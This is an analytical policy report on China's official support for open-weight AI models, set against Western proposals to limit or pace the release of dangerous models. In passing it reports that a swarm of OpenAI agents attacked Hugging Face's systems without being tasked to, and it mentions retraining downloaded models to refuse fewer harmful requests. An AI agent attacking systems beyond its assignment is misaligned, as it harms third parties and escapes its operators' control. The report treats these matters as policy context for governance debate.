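# China's backing for open AI models and what it means for international limits on release

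## Open weights, restraint and the problem of a country that stays out

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are published so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models, and the Chinese government endorses the practice. In the United States, company heads and researchers have begun to argue that AI development is outrunning its safeguards and may need slowing. A group of mostly Western states or firms might agree to delay, limit or withhold the release of dangerous models, forming what this report calls a restraint coalition. Chinese laboratories could continue publishing their models, so the value of such an agreement would depend in large part on how firmly China is committed to open release. Analysts disagree about how firm that commitment is.

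### What it means to publish weights

Most of the leading American models reach the public through an application programming interface, or API. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests to the model over the internet. The developer can therefore log or refuse any request, suspend the account behind it, or switch the model off. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief on Chinese open models, describe release as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone can download. API access falls between the two.

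"Open source" is a looser term, and Chinese policy documents use it for shared code, tools and models alike. Many specialists want to reserve it for models whose developers share the training data and training code as well as the weights, so that an outsider could in principle rebuild the model from scratch. Meinhardt and colleagues note that few developers share that much. For the four Chinese model families they examined, they list the weights, the architecture and some code as open, but do not list training data. The distinction matters less for safety than for science, because a person who wants to use or alter a model needs its weights but not its training data.

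Licences matter even less, because they bind only people who respect them or can be sued. Chinese developers have moved towards permissive ones. Alibaba restricted two versions of its Qwen2.5 model to research in 2024, then released Qwen3 the next year under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work.

Publication is also irreversible. A developer or hosting site can delete the download page, but not the copies already on other people's disks, which can be copied again. If a model turns out to give competent help with an attack, the operator of an API can patch it overnight, but someone who has downloaded the model need not install the patch. They can also train the model further so that it refuses fewer harmful requests. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, made the same point in a July 2026 company statement on open-weight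 models, saying that guardrails on them are hard to apply, their use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw them.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and so has a commercial interest in the question, but Amodei used the statement to oppose a ban on open weights, which he called a public good when the models lack dangerous capabilities. He disagreed with an open letter in which many technology companies had defended open weights. Its signatories held that wide access to capabilities helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, he argued, a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while defence against the virus would take years even in the best case. He wanted testing before release to settle the matter. The dispute affects everything that follows, because the irreversibility of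 a release is a drawback only if the released model does harm on balance.

Hardware limits who can use a downloaded model. Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters and needs powerful computers. But developers often publish small versions alongside the large ones. DeepSeek trained models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters to imitate its R1 model, which has 671 billion. Meinhardt and colleagues report that these smaller models were much cheaper to run.

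Three Chinese model families, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, recur in the debate. Qwen comes from Alibaba Cloud, part of the listed Alibaba Group, which hopes that users of the free models will go on to buy its paid services. The Hangzhou startup DeepSeek, which develops the models of the same name, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which funds it. Kimi belongs to Moonshot AI, a private startup whose backers include Alibaba and its rival Tencent. In December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, including Z.ai, a company with roots in Tsinghua University and some state funding. Developers outside China also build on these models. In September 2025, models adapted from Chinese originals made up 63% of all new adaptations on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

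### The restraint so far proposed

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement with 1,171 signatures in one early count. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no means of deliberately slowing the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for doing so. They did not ask for a slowdown now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this was the letter's main strength, since people who disagree about whether the time has come can still agree to prepare. His post also includes the view that an arrangement could begin with the United States and China alone, because other countries would follow them.

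Amodei went further in September. He said he was persuaded by two developments. AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems, a target nobody had given them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators continuous access to their work, much like an employee's, so they could check safety promises and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors.

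This plan treats China both as a partner in the global step and as the rival the democracies must stay ahead of. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei's wish to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" and his judgement that a global agreement to pause is "unlikely". By November, his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), described the global step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

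The third proposal came from the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that President Trump and six AI firms had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent auditor checks it again. A board committee receives the findings and makes sure the company acts on them. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord is not a law, appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method.

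None of these binds anyone to withhold weights. The July letter is a request for tools. Amodei's plan concerns the speed and safety of development, and its one firm commitment covers evaluators at a single company. The accord governs firms' internal conduct. The closest thing to a limit on release is mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release, which Amodei supported in the July statement for Anthropic. He added that such testing would work only if it were global and the Chinese Communist Party agreed to it, which he thought possible. It remains a proposal, in a country whose government opposes binding global rules. People are still only considering a restraint coalition, and they must weigh China's likely conduct before they build one.

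### Why one absentee matters so much

*From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, is the classic account of this kind of problem. He imagined a low, circular island called Anarchia, where each citizen owns a wedge of land from the centre to the shore and decides how high a dike to build along his stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone, so the island's protection depends on the smallest individual effort, whereas a textbook public good depends on the sum of all efforts. Hirshleifer also described the opposite case, the "best shot", in which only the greatest single effort counts, as when several batteries fire at an incoming missile and one hit is enough.

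Withholding a dangerous capability has the structure of Anarchia's dikes. If twenty laboratories can build a model that gives real help with a biological weapon and nineteen of them keep it on their servers, the public can still download it from the twentieth. A little arithmetic shows how quickly this bites. Suppose that *n* actors could each release such a model, and that each abstains with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that nobody releases it is then

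*P* = *pⁿ*

If ten actors each have a 95% chance of abstaining, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them abstain is about 60%. With twenty actors it is about 36%. Raising that to 95% would require each of the twenty to be about 99.7% likely to abstain.

If one actor abstains with a different probability, *q*, the chance that all of them abstain becomes *q* × *pⁿ⁻¹*, which can never exceed *q*, however likely the others are to abstain. If that actor is certain to release, *q* is zero, and the chance remains zero even if the other nineteen raise their probability of abstaining from 95% to 100%.

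The independence assumption is a pessimistic simplification. A law or a frightening accident would push many actors towards caution together, making the chance that all abstain higher than the simple product. The result also depends on how actors are counted. A dozen or more Chinese organisations publish models. If twelve of them decided independently, and each abstained with probability 0.95, the chance that all twelve abstained would be only 0.54. China behaves as one actor only to the extent that its government can and does decide for all of them, so the government's attitude matters more than that of any firm.

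Once one actor is certain to release a capability, the others can affect only when it becomes public. If the restrained laboratories reach it in January and the holdout is the first to publish an equivalent, in September, restraint has delayed its release by eight months. The length of the real delay, called the release lag, is disputed. Eight months may be plenty for software owners to fix the flaws that a new model can find, but on Amodei's account of biology, a defence would take much longer. The restrained laboratories can also affect the delay. Some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation, and Amodei wrote in the July statement for Anthropic that this lets Chinese firms build much better models than their chip supply would ordinarily allow. If he is right, a coalition that guards its APIs against distillation gains time even though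 it cannot stop the holdout from publishing.

Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, but this may not hold for AI release. On his island of Anarchia, an owner who skimps on his dike floods himself along with everyone else, so each owner is content to match the others and needs only some assurance that they will build. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do. Assurance is then not enough, and someone has to change the payoffs with penalties or rewards. What might persuade a government that stays out of a release agreement depends on which situation it is in. If it fears the same harms as the members and only doubts their good faith, inspections might bring it in. If it gains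 from publication whatever the others do, inspections will not help and the members must offer it something. A government that does not believe in the harms at all has no reason to restrict release.

### When a holdout is structural

A holdout is an actor whose absence from an agreement weakens it. Many holdouts are temporary. They object to a clause or to another government in the talks, and they join once the dispute ends. A structural holdout stays out because of its lasting position and interests, so a change of mood or negotiators would not change its answer. Three things would have to be true for China to be a structural holdout on open models.

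1. China has a lasting interest in release. The benefits it draws from open models, commercial or diplomatic, would have to survive a change in the market or in the risks. Meinhardt and colleagues doubted this in 2025: they saw no sign of an imminent shift, but warned that a serious accident or a threat to national security could lead Beijing to curb open models quickly.
2. Chinese laboratories can produce models that matter. A country that only ever published harmless models could stay outside and do the coalition no damage. The test is whether a Chinese release would contain a capability that the members are withholding, and would arrive soon enough to spoil the purpose. Amodei holds that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, but a model need not be the world's best to be dangerous.
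3. No acceptable price exists for stopping. "Acceptable" has two sides here: there must be no offer that Beijing would take and that the coalition would be willing to make. The condition can hold because Beijing will not sell, or because the one thing it wants, perhaps access to chips, is a thing that Washington will not give.

China's absence from an agreement to limit open models becomes a different problem if any one of three things is true. If its interest in open release is temporary, it may stop on its own, and a coalition could reasonably wait. If its models do not matter, its absence is a diplomatic embarrassment. If concessions would persuade it to join, the task is to bargain.

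There are four competing views of China's position. The first is that openness is a national strategy that Beijing will keep. The second is that it is a business choice, which firms will reverse when closed models become more profitable. The third is that Beijing itself will restrict open release to protect its own security. The fourth is that the West is not practising restraint, so there is nothing for China to stay out of. Three disputed questions help to decide among these views: what China's draft export rules of October 2026 would stop, and whether they would apply to open releases at all; how far Chinese releases undo restraint elsewhere; and whether Beijing would give up openness in exchange for concessions.

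## How the Chinese state has backed open models

The Chinese government included open source in its first national plan for AI in 2017 and has returned to it in its main plans since. The official evidence that Beijing supports open models consists of those plans, a speech by President Xi Jinping and a new international organisation. Officials have offered far more words than money, and since 2025 they have attached conditions to their support.

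### Policy documents from 2017 to 2026

The New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 committed the state to sharing as a principle and introduced the slogan 开源开放 ("open source and openness"), which officials still use. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the plan's drafters could not have had large language models in mind, because Google researchers had only just published the paper that led to them. He says the phrase then suggested open-source development in general and the sharing of technical advances between sectors. Alex Colville, who writes the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's newsletter on Chinese AI, *AI Under Heaven*, similarly reads the slogan as the sharing of any research or technology that could help China develop AI.

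The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, extended support for open source from AI policy to general economic planning. Ministries, local governments and public investors take their priorities from these plans. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), the plan said the state would encourage open-source communities, strengthen their governance, and promote wider sharing of software, hardware designs, datasets and application services. Companies remained free to keep their products closed. Jin and colleagues also found that both the United States and China had policies favouring open-source AI before Washington tightened its controls on high-performance chips, so China's early support was not unusual.

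In July 2025 the World AI Conference, an annual industry and diplomatic gathering in Shanghai, published a plan for a foreign audience. The text, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs titles the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), is a non-binding appeal to "all parties". The fifth of its thirteen points, on openness, calls for cross-border open-source communities and "secure, reliable open-source platforms". It also calls for an "open-source compliance system", safety guidelines for open-source communities, and the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". The plan does not define "non-sensitive", so a government could support all of it and still withhold a model that it judged dangerous. Its examples of resources to share are technical documentation and instructions for using APIs, and it does not mention weights.

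A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as the "AI Plus" opinions. It instructs ministries and provincial governments on spreading AI through the economy. Under the heading "Promote a thriving open-source ecosystem", the State Council told officials to support open-source AI communities, to bring together and open up models, tools and datasets, and to develop projects with international influence. The most concrete measure is for universities to count open-source contributions towards students' course credits and lecturers' professional records. In a separate passage on global cooperation, the State Council called AI an international public good and said it wanted AI technologies to be "open-source and accessible". These instructions bear on open-weight models more directly than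 the earlier documents, because the State Council listed models among the things to share.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, is less specific. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, mentions open source twice in the chapters on digital technology. In a section on the digital economy, the government promises to "strengthen the open-source ecosystem" and refine the mechanisms that support it. In a list of international projects, it promises to speed up the development of "globally open-source technology systems and community ecosystems". The section on building better models covers architectures, training methods and AI agents, but not open source.

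In the plan's next chapter, on regulation, the government promises a system for managing AI risks throughout a model's life, stronger algorithm registration and security assessment, and tiered management of how people apply new technologies. The plan therefore commits the state to both a friendly environment for open source and closer supervision of AI, but it has no rule for cases where the two conflict.

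### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi gave the opening address at the next World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. The official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), contains four observations on how countries should develop AI. The first is that they should seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", so that every sector and business can benefit.

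His second observation was that AI must be "secure and controllable". He said governments should put in place laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. In the same passage he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far in AI. Near the end of the speech he called for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control".

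Commentators disagreed about how to read these passages together. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Xi encouraged open source "without conditions", and the sentence in which he did so contains none. Webster thought it wrong to conclude from that sentence that Xi had backed open weights regardless of safety. He pointed to a long-standing Chinese political formula, used by Xi in 2014, that treats development and security as preconditions of each other, and to a Chinese regulation on generative AI that gives the two equal emphasis. In his view, the government wants both open models and control, and has not yet decided how to balance them.

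Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reached a similar view in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. She took the speech as a sign that China was not ready to abandon open source. She also expected it to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release.

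The rest of the speech supports this more cautious reading. When Xi made commitments, he gave numbers or named partners. Over five years, China would provide 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, set up AI cooperation centres with six international groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. He made no comparable pledge about models, and the verb he used for open source was "encourage".

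The risk passages are also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, noted that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. But "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati found it unclear whether China's leaders share AI safety researchers' worry that a system might pursue goals its makers never intended. The passage could therefore justify limits on open release for reasons that have little to do with the dangers a restraint coalition would care about.

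At the same conference, Ke Jixin, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, came closer to a promise. He said that China would "provide open-source, high-performance large models to the world", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). He also mentioned faster work on key standards and a pilot programme of ethics reviews for AI. His statement is stronger evidence than the slogan because it is about models. But high-performance models need not be China's best, and a vice-minister's speech does not bind the companies that own the models.

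### What Chinese policy means by "open source"

Much of the disagreement about Xi's speech comes from the slogan he used. Colville notes that newspapers such as the *Wall Street Journal* took Xi to be endorsing open-source AI models. But the four-character phrase he used dates from 2017, and state media still apply it to many things besides models. In March 2026 the Xinhua news agency used it in a report on sharing the architecture of AI chips. The 14th Five-Year Plan extended the idea to hardware designs and datasets, and the "AI Plus" opinions extended it to tools. Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud, told China Electronics News (2026) that the meaning of open source was changing from opening source code to opening resources, so that individuals need not repeat a huge investment.

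Open weights are one item on this long list, so a statement in favour of the whole list is weak evidence of support for open weights in particular. Jin and colleagues write that Chinese policymakers have promoted open-weight language models, and cite Xi's call for openness as a sign that this emphasis has become explicit at the highest level, but Xi did not mention weights. The slogan does have some connection to open weights. Webster, who insists on its older and wider meaning, accepts that people now use it to refer to them, and both the State Council and Ke Jixin have explicitly mentioned models.

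Beijing could stop companies from publishing models above a certain level of capability without contradicting its endorsement of open models. If companies remained free to publish everything below that level, officials could still say that they encouraged open source, supported open-source communities and provided good models to the world. The government could class the withheld models as sensitive, a term from the action plan of July 2025. Colville also concludes that the term is vague enough for China's leaders to take frontier models "off the table should the need arise". A ban on all open models, however, would contradict the State Council's instructions of 2025, and Beijing would have to change its policy openly.

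Given these documents, China is unlikely to fully reverse its support for open models in the near future, but it could still limit how capable openly released models can be. A coalition trying to restrict releases would care most about that limit, because it would want to hold back only models with dangerous capabilities.

### WAICO and the first rules for release

On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation a year earlier. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presided, and Homeland Security Newswire reports that the UN secretary-general attended. Colville, citing the *People's Daily*, lists WAICO's aims as helping developing countries build AI capacity, creating an open-source ecosystem and sharing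 good practice in AI governance. These aims do not oblige China to publish any models.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, the development bank that China launched about a decade earlier. In both cases, they argue, Beijing built an institution to meet a need in developing countries before Washington offered an alternative. The bank's loans are complex to arrange, whereas WAICO mainly offers access to models, many of which countries have already downloaded.

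This difference limits how much power the organisation gives China. Homeland Security Newswire warns that an institution which can spread a resource can also ration it, but nobody can ration weights that are already public. China could still use WAICO to ration related support, such as training and technical help, and perhaps access to future models. The founding members are not the countries with the most developed AI systems, which Colville thinks makes it easier for China to set the agenda. Schaefer is more doubtful because China's earlier attempts to set up bodies for governing technology have had little success, and she wants to see a wider range of countries join.

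WAICO gives Beijing somewhat more reason not to end open releases suddenly, because it would lose credibility with the 29 countries it has invited to share in an open-source ecosystem.

Chinese agencies began to set terms for open release in the same month. On the day of Xi's speech, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning ministry, and other departments issued an action plan for international AI cooperation. A State Council summary (2026) lists eight areas, including data, computing power, talent, common rules and standards, and safety governance. LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists "open-source ecosystem sharing" as one of the eight initiatives. The plan does not mention WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) describes the plan as the new organisation's list of tasks.

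In this plan, the planning ministry tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The action plan of July 2025 had already asked for an open-source compliance system, but as part of an appeal to the world, whereas Chinese ministries issued the 2026 plan themselves.

The Newswire also reports that China's standards body has begun to draft rules for how developers release open models and how others reuse them. Because this is a single press report about unfinished drafts, it is good evidence that China is moving towards such rules but weak evidence of what they will require. The rules could require only a clear licence and a description of the model. They could also require a safety test before anyone uploads the weights, which would give the standards body a way to delay or prevent a release.

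China issues some national standards as guidance and others as binding requirements. Seven new standards for connecting AI agents, which Chinese media reported on 23 July 2026, are guidance, according to the National Engineering Research Center for Industrial Control System Information Security's *Weekly Bulletin* (2026), a Chinese digest of industry news. If the standards for open models are also guidance, a developer could legally ignore them, although a company that depends on official goodwill might comply anyway.

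The Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to an early July Reuters report cited by Cheung and Wang. In October the ministry proposed export rules covering AI technologies, which a later section discusses. By the autumn, separate parts of the government were promoting open models abroad, writing standards for them and considering limits on the most advanced ones.

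### What the state provides besides words

Official encouragement has some practical value even without funding. Chinese companies watch political signals closely, and an executive who wants to publish a model can point to a presidential speech. Colville notes that Alibaba announced an open release of Qwen 3.8 two days after Xi spoke, although it had kept the previous version closed. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, since Alibaba also had commercial reasons to publish.

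The best evidence of material support concerns public institutions. According to China Electronics News, industry ministry official Tao Qing said in summer 2026 that a national open-source foundation had taken in more than 50 projects for incubation, and that a national AI open-source community had more than 11 million users and hosted more than 70,000 models. Tao said the ministry would keep improving this infrastructure, including its capacity to help projects expand abroad. Public research institutions, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and universities such as Tsinghua, also share their models on ModelScope, which describes itself as the largest Chinese platform for open models.

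ModelScope also offers the clearest example of free computing power. *The Global Value and Practice of the Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a report by ModelScope staff, states that the platform has made more than 100 million hours of computing on graphics processors available for free and has attracted over 25 million users. That averages about four hours per user, which is enough to try out or adapt a small model but far too little to train a large one. The free computing is also doubtful evidence of state support, because Alibaba founded the platform with a committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional society.

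Direct public funding is harder to connect to openness. The State Council promised more fiscal support and long-term capital for AI in its "AI Plus" opinions, and the government promised in the 15th Five-Year Plan to buy and lease computing services and to lower computing costs for smaller firms. Neither passage favors developers who publish their models, so companies with closed models can benefit just as much.

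Some local governments have policies specifically for open source. China Electronics News names Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Notice on Collecting AI Open-Source Communities and Products* (2025) invited entries from platforms and from developers of models or datasets. A general platform needed at least 10,000 registered developers to qualify, and a model or dataset needed at least 10,000 downloads, so the city was looking for projects that had already succeeded. The call shows official attention, but by itself it doesn't show how much money a project would receive.

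Procurement follows a similar pattern. In 2025 the State Council listed it as a tool for supporting AI in general, and in the 15th plan the government promises to buy more products of independent Chinese innovation. Public buyers may still prefer open models for practical reasons. Cheung and Wang argue that a ministry, bank or military unit that holds the weights can run a model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut it off. Their argument makes public purchases of open models plausible, but it does not show that any rule requires or favours them.

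There is little evidence of legal exemptions for open developers. The open-source passage of the "AI Plus" opinions contains none, and the 15th plan's chapter on AI regulation makes no exception for them when it calls for stronger registration and security assessment. The closest thing to special treatment is in the draft export rules of October 2026, which would create a simplified permit for open-sourcing, but developers would still have to apply for it.

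The state's most important contribution may be permission. Webster argues that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. He infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, three strong models of 2026, as an unacceptable risk. The timing of Kimi K3's release supports this inference. Moonshot AI presented the model in mid-July and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, so officials had more than a week to object to a release the industry was expecting. Permission costs the government nothing, and officials can withdraw it for the next model with a phone call.

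This evidence suggests that the state is unlikely to pay for continued open releases if companies stop finding them worthwhile. No document from 2025 or 2026 sets aside money for publishing weights, and the measures that favour open source, such as hosting platforms and academic credit, cost little. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom Cheung and Wang quote, describes a Chinese approach in which the state prepares the ground, companies run the business and researchers solve the hard technical problems. Under that division of labour, companies pay for training.

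The cost is growing, and Schaefer expects it to make closed models increasingly tempting to firms that need revenue. Paying companies to keep their models open would mean replacing the income they could have earned from closed ones, every year and for every important model. The government could still do this, since it has promised patient capital for AI and could make funding or scarce computing power conditional on publication. Public laboratories might also continue to release models at the state's expense. But the Chinese models that matter most to a restraint coalition come from companies, and so far the state has encouraged and permitted those companies to publish but has not promised to cover their losses.

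## The view that openness is a national strategy Beijing will keep

Some analysts think open release serves Chinese state interests that will outlast any company's business plan. Two American writers make this case in the most detail. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open models help China improve its AI and its manufacturing together. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), an essay in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that they lead other countries to rely on Chinese technology. Chinese officials and state media describe the same releases as a benefit China shares with the world. These accounts point to three state interests: goodwill abroad, influence over technical standards, and customers for Chinese cloud services and chips.

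### Soft power

Few countries have a laboratory that can train a leading model. The others can pay for access to a closed model, usually an American one, or download an open one and adapt it. If the best open model is Chinese, Beijing can present itself as the power that shares AI while Washington restricts it, and hope for support in international bodies in return. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from India's Takshashila Institution, lists geopolitical prestige and influence among five reinforcing reasons for China's open releases.

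Chinese leaders' public statements fit this motive. Luong quotes Premier Li Qiang telling an international audience in 2025 that China was "willing to share indigenous technologies". In September 2026, at the summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, Xi proposed an open-source AI community for its members, with cooperation on language models and training courses. allAfrica's *Kenya*, a commentary sympathetic to China's position, argues that access to a model can matter as much as its sophistication for countries with small research budgets. State media also repeat foreign praise. In October Haiwainet, the website of the *People's Daily* overseas edition, summarised a Kenya Broadcasting Corporation article that described Chinese AI as a way for African countries to escape technological dependence.

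There is real demand for open models in poorer countries, whatever Beijing's reasons for meeting it. *The U.S. Wants Global South Countries to Reject Chinese AI. Will They?*, a China-Global South Project podcast episode with Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, lists what governments there often care about most: price, practical performance, the freedom to customise a model and control over their data. Open-weight models suit all four priorities.

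Richer countries use Chinese weights too, and Homeland Security Newswire gives three examples. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly funded by the government's Geniac programme, is based on DeepSeek V3. The Japanese laboratory Abeja built another Geniac-funded model on Qwen, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, also uses Qwen. But Rakuten's use of DeepSeek became known only when people inspected the model's configuration files. A government that pays for a national model has little reason to advertise its foreign base, so such adoption may bring Beijing little public credit.

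South Korea shows that a country can use Chinese models widely with little political sympathy for Beijing. According to *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times on a Korean think tank's study, accounts based in South Korea published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% were built on Chinese models, up from 22% in 2025 and 1.2% in 2023. The study credits low cost and a wide choice of models. Over the same period, the Korean government was putting around 200 billion won into a programme to make the country less reliant on foreign AI.

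Soft power gives Beijing a lasting reason to keep good free models available, but a weaker reason to publish the most capable ones, because a ministry abroad that wants a cheap assistant in its own language doesn't need a frontier model. In *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, is similarly qualified, expecting China to stay committed to open models "for now".

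### Standard-setting

A developer who starts from a particular model also takes on its file formats, the software that runs it and the habits its users develop. If enough developers start from the same model family, toolmakers support it first and newcomers choose it because the tools work. Luong warns that Chinese base models could become the default starting point worldwide in this way, and that China would then shape the architecture, data formats and security characteristics of AI systems far beyond its borders. She suggests that Congress consider directing American agencies to engage on shared standards and evaluation methods before that happens.

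Some Chinese scholars describe the same effect as a goal. Cheung and Wang quote the law professor Zhang Huibin, who calls the method "using technology to carry rules". He expects countries that accept high-performance open models as a "digital public good" to also accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them, and thinks this works better than exporting rules alone. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) likewise connects China's improving models with its wish to set the rules for using AI. Zhang is an academic, so his article shows that the idea circulates in China but not that officials have adopted it.

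Luong's best evidence that Beijing's interest in openness will last predates language models. In the early 2000s the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched Red Flag Linux, a government-funded project to replace Microsoft Windows. Chinese companies later built alternatives to GitHub, the American site for sharing code, and to the main American tools for developing AI. In 2020 technology companies and state-affiliated bodies founded the OpenAtom Foundation to support open-source projects. This record spans two decades and several changes in technology. But much of this work was meant to end China's reliance on foreign software, which it can also do with models that are open only to Chinese users.

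The benefit from foreign users is less certain. Luong credits DeepSeek's R1 with popularising two techniques that are now standard at leading laboratories. Mixture-of-experts designs activate only part of a model for each query, and chain-of-thought reasoning has a model work through intermediate steps before answering. Neither gives China control, because American laboratories can use both without permission. The models' licences also give it little control. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, August 2026), a *China Daily* article republished by China's trade promotion council, reported a Hugging Face count of 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters. Of these, 81% used the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, and none barred commercial use.

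Chinese models could carry political norms more directly. Luong notes that they may censor topics to comply with Chinese regulation. Developers who adapt these models may inherit the censorship unless they train it out, so a national model built on Chinese weights could answer some questions in line with Chinese rules even if no government had agreed to a standard.

### Ecosystem capture

Running a model's weights takes computers, cloud services and engineers, all of which cost money. Sharma argues that China gives away the model to sell these other parts. Alibaba uses Qwen to bring customers to Alibaba Cloud, and its AI revenue there helps justify about $17 billion a year of new infrastructure. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Sharma points out that Meta's licence for its Llama models also contains a commercial restriction.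 Companies have their own reasons for such arrangements, but she thinks the state has a stake in the Chinese ones because the money ends up in chips and data centres that it promotes and finances.

Chips are the clearest case. Most AI developers write for CUDA, the software that runs Nvidia's processors, so a rival's new chip starts with few users and little software. An open model that many people want to run gives Chinese chipmakers something to optimise for, and Sharma expects chipmakers to build for the models people already use. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in an unusual data format, which it said "is designed for the next generation of domestically produced chips". Eight Chinese chipmakers had its next major model running on their hardware the day it was released in spring 2026.

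The chipmakers' readiness also suggests that Chinese companies can cooperate on hardware without publishing weights, which limits the argument. To have the model working on the first day, the chipmakers presumably received it, or detailed information about it, before the public did. Publishing weights is useful mainly for creating demand for Chinese chips among outsiders, and China cannot yet meet much of that demand. Cheung and Wang cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and that production capacity remains a constraint.

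Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the same combination of models and infrastructure at two large companies. Alibaba has joined its models, chips, platforms and applications into one system. Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, has begun releasing some of them while investing in its own chips and development software. Hugging Face thinks this can help Baidu attract developers and influence standards.

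### Luong's two feedback loops

Luong explains how openness could strengthen China over time through two self-reinforcing processes, which she calls the digital loop and the physical loop.

The digital loop begins when a laboratory publishes a model under a permissive licence. Developers download it and adapt it for their own tasks, and some publish the results. Chinese laboratories can then improve on a rival's model without paying to train one from scratch. DeepSeek, for example, adapted a Qwen model and claimed the result could outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. Successful releases also help new companies attract staff, investors and customers, which gives them more talent and money for the next model. Better models bring in more users, and the loop repeats.

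The physical loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer takes an open model and trains a small version of it for one job, such as spotting defects on a production line. Using the model produces data about that line that can't be collected from the internet. The manufacturer improves the model with this data, then gives it harder work, which produces richer data. In Luong's example, a factory in Guangdong used high-definition cameras to improve its quality inspection. Equipment repair rates fell by 20%, and the factory saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

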